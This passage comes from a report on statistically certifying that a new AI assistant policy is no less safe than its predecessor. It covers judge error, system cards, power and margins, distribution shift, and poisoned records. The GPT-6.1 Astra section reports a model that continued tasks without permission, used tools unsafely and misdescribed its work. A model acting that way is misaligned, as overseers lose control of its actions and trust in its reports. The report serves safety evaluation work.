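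where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Only the difference between the two costs matters. Costs of 3 and 1 imply the same probability, 88%, as costs of −7 and −9. Subtracting 10 from every cost would therefore fit the comparisons equally well, and could turn an unsafe model into a safe one at τ = 0. Safe RLHF avoids this with extra loss terms that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues left those terms out.

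Testing the difference from a baseline solves the problem. For each test prompt x_i, the operator generates a response y_i from the candidate and a response y_i⁰ from the baseline, and computes

d_i = C(x_i, y_i) − C(x_i, y_i⁰)

Any constant added to the costs cancels, even if it varies from prompt to prompt. With a margin m on the cost scale, she accepts the candidate if

d̄ + t · s_d/√n ≤ m

where d̄ and s_d are the average and standard deviation of the differences. The proof is the same as for HC-RLHF, with d_i − m in place of the cost. For training, she can generate the baseline's responses once, store them, and apply the pessimistic constraint to the differences. Keeping the baseline always meets this requirement, whereas under an absolute threshold the original model might itself be over the limit.

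Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 4. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, the allowance is about 0.08. At a margin of 0.1, the candidate passes if its average cost is no more than 0.02 above the baseline's. If the candidate's response to a single prompt has a cost 0.1 higher than the baseline's, people would pick it as the more harmful one 52.5% of the time.

Averaging costs is still risky. If a candidate lowers the cost by 0.5 on 98% of prompts and raises it by 20 on the other 2%, its average falls by 0.09 and it looks safer than the baseline. Slightly more polite answers to harmless questions would outweigh some very harmful answers. An operator worried about serious harm should mark each response as harmful or harmless and test the rate of harmful ones, as in the earlier examples. This again requires a cut-off, which has to come from people's judgements of individual responses.

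### How errors in scoring enter the test

Write the cost as C = H + e, where H is the true harm on the same scale and e is the cost model's error. The expected difference between the candidate and the baseline is then

(average H under the candidate − average H under the baseline) + (average e under the candidate − average e under the baseline)

Training rewards the candidate for responses to which the cost model assigns low costs. A response can have a low cost because it is harmless or because the cost model underrates its harm, and the candidate will tend to produce more of both kinds. The baseline had no such training, so the cost model may not underrate the harm of its responses to the same extent. If it doesn't, the errors won't cancel when the two policies are compared.

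Held-out prompts don't help here, because the cost model makes the same mistakes on new prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that training can raise a reward model's score while the responses get worse, and the same applies to their cost model.

The effect is easier to see with a judge that flags responses as harmful or not. Let T be the share of harmful responses that it flags, F the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake, and R the true harmful rate. Then

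flagged rate = F + (T − F) · R

Suppose the baseline gives harmful responses to 2% of prompts, and the judge flags 80% of its harmful responses and 1% of its harmless ones. The judge then flags 2.58% of the baseline's responses overall. The candidate gives harmful responses to 4% of prompts, but they are subtler, so the judge flags only 40% of them. If it still flags 1% of the harmless ones, it flags 2.56% of the candidate's responses overall. With enough prompts, the candidate would pass a test at a margin of 0.1 percentage points, even though it is harmful twice as often as the baseline.

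Even if T and F are the same for both assistants, the judge multiplies the difference between them by T − F. With T = 0.8 and F = 0.01, a real increase of 0.5 points appears as 0.395. The operator has to multiply her margin by the same factor, which changes nothing if the margin is zero.

### Correcting for the judge

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve the equation for the true rate:

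R = (flagged rate − F) / (T − F)

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978. The operator estimates T and F on responses that both people and the judge have marked, and the confidence interval has to allow for errors in those estimates too. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones. Getting an interval narrower than 10 percentage points takes about 200 human-marked answers, even if the judge marks an unlimited number. Lee and colleagues also show how to shorten the interval by choosing how many correct and how many incorrect answers people mark.

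Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the same equation into a safety test against an absolute limit α on the harmful rate. The judge's flagged rate must be below

F + (T − F)α − z · √( α′(1 − α′)/N + α² · T(1 − T)/n₁ + (1 − α)² · F(1 − F)/n₀ )

where α′ = F + (T − F)α, N is the number of responses that only the judge has marked, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses marked by people, and z is 1.645 for an error level of 5%. The three terms under the root cover the noise in the flagged rate, in T and in F.

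The correction can remove all the benefit of using the judge. Suppose the limit is 3%, T is 0.8, F is 0.01, the judge has marked 10,000 responses, and people have marked 500, of which 10 were harmful. To pass, the judge must flag fewer than 2.37% of the model's responses, which corresponds to an estimated harmful rate of 1.74%. If the operator used only the 500 human marks, the estimate would have to be below 1.75%. The 10,000 judged responses don't help her because she estimates T from only 10 harmful responses and F is similar in size to the harmful rate she is measuring.

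Feng and colleagues derive the general condition under which a judge helps, which is easier to meet when the judge has a high T and a low F. Their synthetic tests used a limit of 25%, where a judge's false alarms matter far less than they do for rare harms. They also tested the responses of Alpaca-7B, an early open model, to prompts from the Safe RLHF data. The method kept wrong approvals at the intended 5%, but it beat human marks alone only when the judge was reliable. Their theorem on this error control includes an extra term that disappears only as the samples grow, although they describe the control as holding in finite samples. They also warn that the normal approximation may not hold when failures are rare.

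Prediction-powered inference, a more general correction, measures the average gap between the judge's marks and people's marks on a small set and subtracts it from the judge's result on a large one, without estimating T and F. *Noisy but Valid* found it usually more powerful than the paper's own test, but less useful for finding out what is wrong with a judge. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the approach to search rankings, measuring the judge's bias instead of trying to build a better judge.

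For a comparison with a baseline, the operator can apply the correction to the differences between the two assistants:

Δ̂ = (average judged difference over N prompts) + (average of human difference − judged difference over n prompts)

This estimator has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, with the judge in place of the outcome model. It works even if the judge is more lenient towards the candidate, as long as people mark both assistants' responses to the n prompts. Calibrating the judge only on the baseline's responses would not correct for that leniency.

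In the earlier example with 4,000 human-marked prompts, the allowance was 0.0042. Suppose the judge also marks both assistants on 40,000 other prompts, its differences have the same standard deviation of 0.161, and the gap between human and judged differences has a standard deviation of 0.10. The allowance falls to

1.645 × √( 0.161²/40,000 + 0.10²/4,000 ) = 0.0029

This is a useful gain, but nearly all of the remaining error comes from the human marks.

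Uncorrected intervals also fail when comparing models, as they did for Landesberg and Narayan's single policies. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports win rates for three pairs of models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. When the judge was substantially biased, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals, including those from a form of prediction-powered inference, were reliable.

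All of these corrections are limited by the accuracy of the human labels. Feng and colleagues point out that people often disagree about what is safe, so the labels that serve as ground truth are themselves uncertain.

### How developers compare a new model with its predecessor

AI companies usually publish a system card for each major model that reports the model's capabilities and safety tests. These cards often compare the new model with the one it replaces, as a relative safety test requires.

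Some system cards give enough detail for a reader to run the test. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% (±0.29%) of harmful requests, compared with 97.27% (±0.43%) for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4. The lower bound on the difference is above zero whether the ± figures are standard errors or 95% limits, so the new model would pass on those prompts even with the allowed margin set to zero.

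More recent cards also describe comparisons in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model performs "comparably" to Claude Opus 4.8 on harmlessness and invents facts slightly more often. The summary doesn't say how large a difference can be and still count as comparable.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol and gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). On requests that combine text and images, it reports a decline in the hate category that "is not statistically significant". As in the earlier example of 10 and 15 harmful responses, such a decline may still be larger than an operator would tolerate, and the card states no margin for this result.

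The choice of prompts also favours the new model. OpenAI built one of its main test sets around cases where its existing models did not yet respond well, and designed the fixed jailbreaks to defeat earlier models. Such sets contain the old model's failures but not those unique to the new one, so a new model that was no safer overall would still tend to score better. OpenAI says that the scores don't represent ordinary traffic and that it expects older models to score lower on the jailbreaks. To compare two models fairly, a developer has to choose prompts without regard to which model fails on them.

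Companies do release models that have become worse on some measure:

- For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which it largely dealt with by changing the instructions that its own app gives the model.
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk from misaligned behaviour as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. On most alignment measures, Anthropic found it better than its predecessor, with a few minor regressions.
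- OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on a test where GPT-5.4 had scored 99.8%, as the commentator thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, notes. He considers the older score too high for a realistic test.

Such releases may be reasonable. With dozens of measures, a new model that is equally safe will look worse on some of them by chance, and a rule against any apparent decline would block almost every release. This is why the formal methods set a margin in advance. A company that waits until it has seen the results to decide whether a regression is minor can choose a margin that lets the model pass. Changing an app's instructions is a fair remedy if the company then tests the model with those instructions, since the model and its instructions together form the policy that users interact with. But customers who use the model without the app don't get that protection.

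Whether a new model is judged no less safe than the old one also depends on which tests are used. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, as reported in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

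On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra and gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. OpenAI had intended the model to handle harder tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

In OpenAI's tests, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used external tools when doing so was unsafe, and inaccurately described what it had done. Mint also reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. In this report's terms, persistence was a goal outcome, while staying within scope and reporting honestly were guardrails. The goal and the guardrails may be hard to separate, because a model that gives up less often when it meets an obstacle has more opportunities to bypass it.

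The public knows little about the criterion. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reports its work, which sounds like an absolute requirement. But Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Jain also said the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which suggests a relative one. These reports don't name the evaluations or say how many tasks they contained, how far the scores fell, or what decline OpenAI would have accepted.

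OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the apparent decline on hateful images, so it can't have required that model to match its predecessor on every measure. It may have treated scope and honesty as more important, or the declines in GPT-6.1 may have been larger. Without the numbers, an outsider can't rule out that the declines in GPT-6.1 were partly noise. Even if they were, the decision wouldn't be wrong if the burden of proof was on the candidate.

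## What a certificate costs in reward and data

When a safety test rejects a good candidate, users miss the improvement it would have brought. The operator can make such rejections rarer by collecting more data, tolerating a larger loss on the guardrail or accepting a higher risk of error. For a single guardrail, she can calculate in advance how much of each would be needed.

### Power and sample size

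The power of a test is the probability that it accepts a candidate with a given true effect. Let Δ be the candidate's true harmless rate minus the baseline's, m a fixed margin, σ the standard deviation of the paired differences and n the number of prompts. With a normal bound, the test accepts the candidate if the average difference, minus z_α · σ/√n, is above −m. That average is roughly normal around Δ, so

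power = Φ( (Δ + m) · √n / σ − z_α )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z_α is 1.645 for α = 0.05. For a power of 1 − β, the expression in brackets must equal z_β, which is 0.842 for 80% power. Solving for n gives

n = ( (z_α + z_β) · σ / (Δ + m) )²

Schultzberg and colleagues plan guardrail tests on the assumption that the candidate is exactly as safe as the baseline. With σ = 0.161, as in the 4,000-prompt example, and a margin of 0.005, the test needs (2.487 × 0.161/0.005)², or about 6,400 paired prompts. With only 4,000, such a candidate would pass 63% of the time. A margin of 0.002 raises the requirement to about 40,000, because halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed.

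The formula depends only on the sum Δ + m, so a real improvement helps as much as an equal increase in the margin. At a margin of 0.005, certifying a candidate that is 0.002 better than the baseline takes about 3,300 prompts. Certifying one that is 0.002 worse, which is still within the margin, takes about 17,800.

These figures all assume a normal bound. Certifying the equally safe candidate at a margin of 0.005 takes 6,400 prompts with that bound, about 19,400 with the Maurer–Pontil bound, and about 267,000 with Hoeffding's.

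The guardrail usually determines the size of the test. Suppose the candidate raises the share of helpful responses from 60% to 65%, and the differences in helpfulness marks have a standard deviation of 0.6. Detecting that gain with 80% power takes about 900 prompts, a seventh of the number the guardrail needs. *A Bayesian framework to evaluate non-inferiority in randomized controlled trials* notes that clinical non-inferiority trials are also often larger than trials designed to show a benefit, because the margin is usually smaller than the benefit researchers hope to find.

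### What each margin allows

Suppose the assistant answers a million prompts a month. The candidate's five-point gain then means 50,000 more helpful responses a month. The baseline already gives 20,000 harmful responses a month. The table compares the candidate's gain with the largest loss in safety that each margin permits.

| Margin | Prompts needed by an equally safe candidate | Extra harmful responses permitted per month | Helpful responses gained per extra harmful one, at worst |
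|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 1,600 | 10,000 | 5 |
| 0.005 | 6,400 | 5,000 | 10 |
| 0.002 | 40,000 | 2,000 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 160,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 0 | no number is enough | 0 | – |

In the last row, Δ + m is zero, so the power is Φ(−1.645), or 5%, no matter how much data the operator collects. If a candidate exactly matches the baseline on three guardrails and the tests are independent, it passes all three about once in 8,000 attempts.

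A "no regression" rule that requires such proof on every guardrail would therefore almost never allow a change that makes answers clearer without affecting safety.

A rule that forbids only statistically significant regressions is too lenient with small samples, as the earlier example of 10 and 15 harmful responses showed. A candidate that is 0.005 worse than the baseline would pass 83% of the time on 500 prompts and 37% on 4,000. A small margin, with enough data to test it, avoids both problems.

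### Rare harms

Some harms are so serious that the operator wants an absolute limit on them, such as one in 10,000 responses. If she tests n prompts and sees no harm, the 95% upper limit on the true rate p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Certifying a limit of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no harmful responses. A model at that limit would still produce about 100 harmful responses per million prompts, which is 100 a month if it receives a million prompts a month.

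A model that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If its true rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a harmful response. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is still only 74%. To give a model at half the limit an 80% chance of passing, the operator needs about 194,000 trials and a rule that allows up to 12 harmful responses.

Comparing a new policy with the baseline also takes a lot of data. Suppose both assistants do harm once in 10,000 prompts, always on different prompts, and the operator wants to rule out a doubling of the rate. The operator would need about 124,000 paired prompts, according to the sample-size formula.

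She needs far fewer trials if she knows where the harm occurs. If only dangerous prompts can lead to it, and they make up a tenth of traffic, the overall limit of one in 10,000 becomes one in 1,000 on those prompts. About 3,000 trials on dangerous prompts, all without harm, would then be enough. But this assumes she is right that the other nine-tenths of traffic can't lead to harm.

### How many accepted policies are unsafe

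The share of accepted policies that are unsafe depends on the pool of candidates as well as on α. If a share U of all candidates is unsafe, the unsafe ones pass with probability a, and the safe ones pass with probability g, then the unsafe share of the accepted policies is

U · a / ( U · a + (1 − U) · g )

In the earlier example of 100 candidates, U = 0.9, a = 0.05 and g = 0.5, which gives about 47%.

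If she lowers α to 1% on the same data, the harmful share falls to about 27%, but good candidates then pass only a quarter of the time. A better pool of candidates lowers the harmful share more. With 50 harmful and 50 good candidates at the original α, only 9% of the accepted policies would be harmful.

The 5% pass rate applies to candidates that only just exceed the margin. A candidate one standard error further beyond it passes about 0.4% of the time. Most of the harmful policies that pass will therefore exceed the margin only slightly, unless very bad candidates greatly outnumber the rest.

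The share of significant results that are false depends on the pool of changes being tested. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* analysed 4,964 effects from 2,766 website experiments and estimated that 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false. The main cause was that about 70% of the changes had no effect. With that many, about 10% of significant results would be false even if the tests detected every real effect. These false discoveries were changes with no effect rather than harmful ones, so the figures don't estimate how often guardrails fail.

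Stopping a test as soon as the result looks favorable leads to more false discoveries. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, found that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Among those experiments, the share of false discoveries rose from 33% to 40%.

### Choosing the margin

The US Food and Drug Administration recommends basing margins on past trials of the standard drug against a placebo, according to *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy*. Researchers take the lower confidence limit on the drug's benefit in those trials and set a margin that preserves a meaningful part of it, typically at least half.

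This rule works poorly for an assistant. Suppose a version without safety training gives harmful responses to 12% of prompts and the baseline to 2%, and the lower limit on the difference is 9 points. Preserving half of that benefit would permit a margin of 4.5 points, which would let the harmful response rate rise from 2% to 6.5%. The operator would have to preserve about 95% of the benefit to get a margin near 0.5 points.

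She can instead work from the last column of the table. If she judges that one harmful response cancels the benefit of 25 helpful ones, a five-point gain in helpfulness justifies an increase in harm of at most 0.05/25 = 0.002, the break-even margin. A candidate that offers a smaller gain should get a smaller margin, but a fixed company-wide margin is the same for every candidate.

When people disagree about such judgements, she can ask several of them. *A Bayesian non-inferiority approach using experts' margin elicitation* asked 44 experts to judge an acceptable margin and the relative severity for each of four rare safety events in a trial with pregnant women at risk of premature delivery. The researchers then adapted the tolerated error rates to the severity of each event. *Practical approaches to Bayesian sample size determination in non-inferiority trials* suggests reporting the probability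 of non-inferiority for several margins when investigators can't agree on one. With either approach, choosing the margin after seeing the results can raise the error rate above its stated level, a concern that *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) cites.

### Choosing the error level

Conventional levels such as 5% imply a view about costs, even if nobody chose them for that reason. Suppose every false acceptance costs K points and every false rejection costs one. A candidate just over the limit passes with probability α, for an expected cost of Kα. One just inside it fails with probability close to 1 − α. The larger of these two costs is as small as possible when they are equal:

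α = 1 / (K + 1)

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, points out that a 5% significance level implies that a false acceptance is 19 times as bad as a false rejection, and a 1% level implies that it is 99 times as bad.

These penalties ignore the size of the mistake. If the penalty instead grows in proportion to how much worse the chosen option is, mistakes near the limit hardly matter, and a strict level is much harder to justify. Tetenov reports that a 5% level then requires K = 102, and a 1% level requires K = 970. Someone who minds losses three times as much as missed gains should test at 34%, and someone who minds them equally should test at 50%, which means choosing whichever option looks better.

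An operator can also choose α by minimising the expected cost of both errors, an approach that *Perspective from the Literature on the Role of Expert Judgment* (2018) credits to Mudge and colleagues. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be as safe as the baseline or 0.005 worse, and is five points more helpful in either case. Rejecting the safe one forgoes 50,000 helpful responses a month. If one harmful response outweighs w helpful ones, accepting the harmful candidate has a net cost of 5,000w − 50,000. Let R be the second cost divided by the first, and let s = m√n/σ. The best critical value is

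z = s/2 + ln(R)/s

| One harmful response outweighs | Best α, 4,000 prompts | Safe candidate passes | Best α, 16,000 prompts | Safe candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 helpful ones (R = 1) | 16% | 84% | 2.5% | 98% |
| 40 helpful ones (R = 3) | 6.2% | 66% | 1.2% | 95% |
| 110 helpful ones (R = 10) | 1.6% | 42% | 0.5% | 92% |

The best α falls as the data grow, because the operator can then reduce both kinds of error. If α is fixed, as is usual, the extra data only help the operator accept more good candidates. The best α also depends on the share of candidates that are harmful. If nine in ten were harmful, R would be nine times as large, and the 6.2% in the table would fall to 0.4%.

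The margin and the error level are both ways of being cautious, so an operator can easily count the same concern twice. A candidate just over the break-even margin does almost no net damage, because its helpfulness nearly makes up for its harm. An operator who cared only about the expected balance of help and harm would accept any candidate whose estimated loss was inside that margin. Testing at the 5% level as well makes sense only if she has another reason for caution.

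The best significance level for a decision depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, so it can vary widely. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of withholding a good one. The standard level is 2.5%, but they found that the best level was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and which they treat as having no existing therapy, and 1.2% for prostate cancer. By analogy, an operator whose baseline policy often does serious harm should require less evidence that a replacement is safe than one whose baseline is nearly harmless.

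### How much data is worth collecting

We can use the same losses to decide when to stop collecting data. In the middle row of the table, the expected loss from mistakes is equivalent to about 13,000 helpful responses a month with 4,000 prompts and about 2,100 with 16,000. Grading the extra 12,000 pairs is worthwhile if it costs less than the value of 11,000 helpful responses for each month the decision will last.

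Bouman, ten Cate-Hoek and colleagues (2015), in *Sample Size Estimation for Non-Inferiority Trials*, made this calculation for a medical trial. After a blood clot in the leg, patients usually wore compression stockings for two years to prevent lasting pain and swelling. The trial would test whether some could safely stop earlier. Bouman and colleagues call the choice of margin arbitrary. Under the usual approach, they set it at 7.5 percentage points to preserve about 70% of the stockings' estimated benefit, which required 788 patients.

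Their alternative was to model each treatment's lifetime costs and health effects, value a year of healthy life at €20,000, and simulate how much trials of different sizes would improve the eventual decision. They used no margin, significance level or power. The value of the information levelled off at about €94.5 million with 500 patients, or €92 million after subtracting the cost of the trial.

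The exact figure of 500 deserves little weight, since they compared only eight trial sizes. At €5,000 per patient, the 288 extra patients in the conventional design would cost about €1.4 million, a small sum compared with the trial's value. The stronger argument for their method is that it counts the new treatment's advantages, which are the reason for running a non-inferiority trial. They concede that the method takes much more work and depends on a contested price for health.

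### The case for strict tests

One argument for a low α is that it discourages people from proposing bad candidates. Tetenov treats approval as a game in which a proponent knows whether an idea is good, pays c to test it, and gains b if the regulator accepts it. Testing a bad idea is profitable only if its chance of acceptance exceeds c/b, so a regulator who sets α at that ratio deters proponents from testing bad ideas. This matters most when bad ideas are common.

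*Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) estimates the ratio of trial cost to approval value for drugs. An average final-stage trial cost $119.2 million and approval was worth about $802 million, so a significance level of 14.9% would be enough to deter bad proposals. For the best-selling tenth of drugs, assuming average trial costs, that level would be 2.7%.

If a team gains $100,000 when its new version of the assistant is accepted, and a version costs $100 to produce and submit, α would have to be below 0.1%. When versions are that cheap, it may be easier to raise the cost c, for example by charging each team for its own fresh test prompts. The argument is weaker when engineers don't know whether their version is safe, although Tetenov extends it to that case under further assumptions.

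A false acceptance can also last a long time. Berman and colleagues assume that a false discovery stops experimenters from looking for something better, and estimate the expected loss at 1.95% in lift, the relative improvement in the outcome. When the accepted policy violates a guardrail, the harm also continues until the operator notices, and a serious injury can't be undone. The operator can't sensibly express such an injury as a number of helpful responses, so a fixed limit on the probability of error is easier to defend than a calculation that gives the injury an invented value.

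### How caution can cause harm

A strict test can also reject a safer candidate and keep a more harmful baseline in service. Suppose a candidate cuts the harmful rate from 2% to 1.5%, which would prevent 5,000 harmful responses a month. On 4,000 prompts, with a margin of zero and σ = 0.161, the candidate fails 37% of the time with a normal bound and more than 99% of the time with the Maurer–Pontil bound.

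Several economists therefore object to using hypothesis tests for such decisions. Manski and Tetenov (2016), in *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice*, describe power as "at most loosely connected" to effective treatment choice. They would instead choose a sample size that brings the expected result close to the best possible. *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* finds that choosing the treatment with the better average result comes much closer to optimal than the usual tests do.

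That conclusion applies when both treatments are new to the doctor and a single outcome captures what matters. It applies less well to a guardrail, because average harmlessness doesn't account for the gain in helpfulness or any special aversion to new harm. But when the candidate is meant to make the assistant safer, harmlessness is the goal, and a 5% test at a margin of zero is hard to justify by expected harm alone.

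*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) argues that rules based on average loss are too sensitive to sampling error. It instead minimises the average squared loss, which gives large mistakes more weight. The resulting rule assigns the new treatment to a fraction of people that rises with the strength of the evidence. An operator could likewise send a tenth of traffic to a promising candidate that narrowly failed certification. This would limit the total harm and produce new data, but the candidate would still lack a certificate, and the users who received its responses would bear the full risk.

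## When a certified policy can still reduce safety

A certificate covers one replacement and only the outcomes the operator recorded, averaged over prompts like those in the test data. A candidate can pass a correctly computed test and still do more harm than the baseline if conditions change after release, some records are false, or the operator didn't measure the harm.

### When the mix of prompts changes

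Suppose a tenth of prompts are dangerous when the operator runs her test. The baseline responds harmfully to 20% of them and the candidate to 24%, and neither responds harmfully to any other prompts. The candidate is 0.4 percentage points worse overall, which is within the margin of 0.5. A year later, dangerous prompts make up a fifth of traffic. The gap is now 0.8 points, which exceeds the margin, although neither assistant has changed.

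Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, study this kind of change, in which the proportions of groups shift but each group stays the same internally. Their method, Shifty, multiplies each test record from group t by

φ(t) = (share of group t after deployment) / (share of group t in the test data)

and computes the confidence bound from the reweighted records. In the example, dangerous prompts get a weight of 2 and the others 0.89. An operator who knows only a range for each future share can have Shifty find the mix in that range with the worst bound, and require the candidate to pass there.

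This protection takes more data. Dangerous prompts produce all the differences between the two assistants, so doubling their weight roughly doubles the standard deviation. With 4,000 prompts, the allowance for error rises from 0.0042 to 0.0084, and bringing it back to 0.0042 takes four times as many prompts. If the operator can choose her prompts, she should instead draw a fifth of them from the dangerous group, which takes only twice the original number.

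Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on US census records from 1994, predicting who earned more than $50,000. They limited racial disparities in the predictions and then changed the proportions of men and women. Earlier methods sometimes broke the limits after the change, while Shifty's models did not. They report no loss of accuracy given enough data. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the code and confirmed the fairness result but not the claim about accuracy. Some loss would not be surprising, because the method guards against population mixes that may never occur.

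Reweighting groups of old prompts cannot correct for changes in the prompts within a group. If people find better ways to phrase dangerous requests, the candidate policy might respond harmfully to 40% of the rephrased requests, and the old prompts contain no evidence of that.

### When outcomes drift over time

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) treats gradual change as a forecasting problem. It requires the new policy to be at least as good as the baseline at a chosen future time, with probability at least 1 − α.

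Limiting how fast the environment changes is not enough to make this possible. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, a total change of 0.001 in the transition probabilities could move a policy's value by 9.9 from one episode to the next, when the value can never exceed 100. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume that each policy's value follows a smooth trend. Their method, SPIN, tests a candidate as follows:

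1. For each past episode, use importance weights to estimate how well the policy would have done.
2. Fit a curve to these estimates, such as a sum of sine waves, and extend it to the future date.
3. Flip the signs of the curve's errors at random and refit it many times, to find out how uncertain the forecast is.
4. Accept the candidate only if the lower bound on its forecast is above the upper bound on the baseline's.

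In one experiment, a simulated recommender served a user whose interests changed with the seasons. The table compares SPIN with an ordinary safety test that assumes nothing changes, both at an error level of 5%.

| Speed of change | Unsafe, ordinary test | Unsafe, SPIN | Average gain, ordinary test | Average gain, SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Slow | 19.8% | 4.7% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
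| Medium | 15.3% | 6.4% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Fast | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The ordinary test did worst when change was slow, so an operator can't safely ignore slow changes in her traffic. Slow change leaves the bounds tight around an outdated average, while fast change adds noise that makes the test keep the baseline more often.

When nothing changed, SPIN gained about a quarter less than the ordinary test. Part of that shortfall may be avoidable, because SPIN bounds the two policies separately. Forecasting the difference between them, as in a paired comparison, should make the test less cautious.

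SPIN also can't handle sudden jumps, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. If someone publishes a new way to get around an assistant's refusals, the past trend can't predict the following week.

### When the new policy changes its surroundings

An assistant that answers dangerous prompts more often may attract more of them. The operator's test prompts came from people using the baseline, so they can't reveal this effect. SPIN assumes it doesn't occur, and *Conformal Policy Control* likewise assumes a stationary environment, where the only difference between past and future is the change in the policy's actions.

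*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) drops that assumption for planners whose surroundings react to them. From data collected under the current policy, the method computes a safety radius q that is large enough with high probability. For the next policy, it uses

next radius = q + M

where M is the most that the reaction to the new policy could add. After the update, the planner collects new data and recalibrates q. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses the same kind of offset, and assumes that some known function of the two policies limits how much worse the outcome can get. *InvEvolve* (2026), which uses a language model to write rules for managing stock, adjusts its certificates for the discrepancy between replayed and future conditions.

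M is hard to determine. A robot's designer may know how fast nearby objects can move, but nobody has a comparable limit on how users will respond to a more permissive assistant. If the operator's honest value of M exceeds her margin, she can't certify the candidate from old data.

Checking each action during use doesn't require forecasting how conditions will change. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms on simulated patients with diabetes. Policies that had met their safety constraints in training often broke them on unseen patients. Adding a shield that predicted the effect of each action and blocked unsafe ones increased the time that blood sugar stayed in range by 13% to 14% for strong algorithms. However, the shield relies on a learned model of the patient, so it can fail when that model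 is wrong.

### When some records are false

Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied how many false records can make a safety test accept a policy worse than the baseline. They used a small grid problem and a simulator of diabetes treatment, each with 1,500 genuine records, and assumed the false records were as damaging as possible. The test could be misled by 49 false records, about 3% of the total, when it used ordinary importance weights, and by a single false record when it used self-normalised weights.

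Large weights cause the damage. If the baseline took some action with a probability of 0.02, a candidate that always takes it gives that record a weight of 50. In a log of 4,000 records, one such response wrongly marked as harmless raises the estimated harmless rate by 50/4,000, or 1.25 points, which is two and a half times the usual margin of 0.5 points. No confidence bound allows for this error, because the bounds assume every record is genuine.

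Ozisik and Thomas's defence, Panacea, caps the weights. The user states the largest number of false records, k, and the largest amount, a, by which they may raise the lower bound. With n genuine records and Hoeffding's inequality, the cap is

c = a / ( √(ln(1/δ)/2n) − √(ln(1/δ)/2(n + k)) + k/(n + k) )

In the diabetes simulation, with self-normalised weights and a = 0.01, it took 65 false records instead of one to get the bad policy accepted. With ordinary weights and a = 0.1, even 150 weren't enough in either problem. A loose setting of a = 0.5 helped much less, raising the number only from 49 to 59 in the diabetes simulation.

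When the margin is small, this defence can reject safe candidates. With 4,000 genuine records, at most ten false ones and δ = 0.05, setting a = 0.1 allows a cap of about 40. But an operator with a margin of 0.005 might want a = 0.0025, which lowers the cap to about 1. The test could then underestimate the harmless rate by up to ten percentage points for a candidate that moves a tenth of its probability to different actions, so that candidate would almost never pass.

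She is better off grading fresh responses if she can, because every prompt then counts equally. One wrong mark changes the average difference by 0.025 points, and ten change it by 0.25. She could estimate how many wrong marks to expect by having a second person mark a random sample. Panacea also needs this estimate and can't produce it.

### When one group bears the harm

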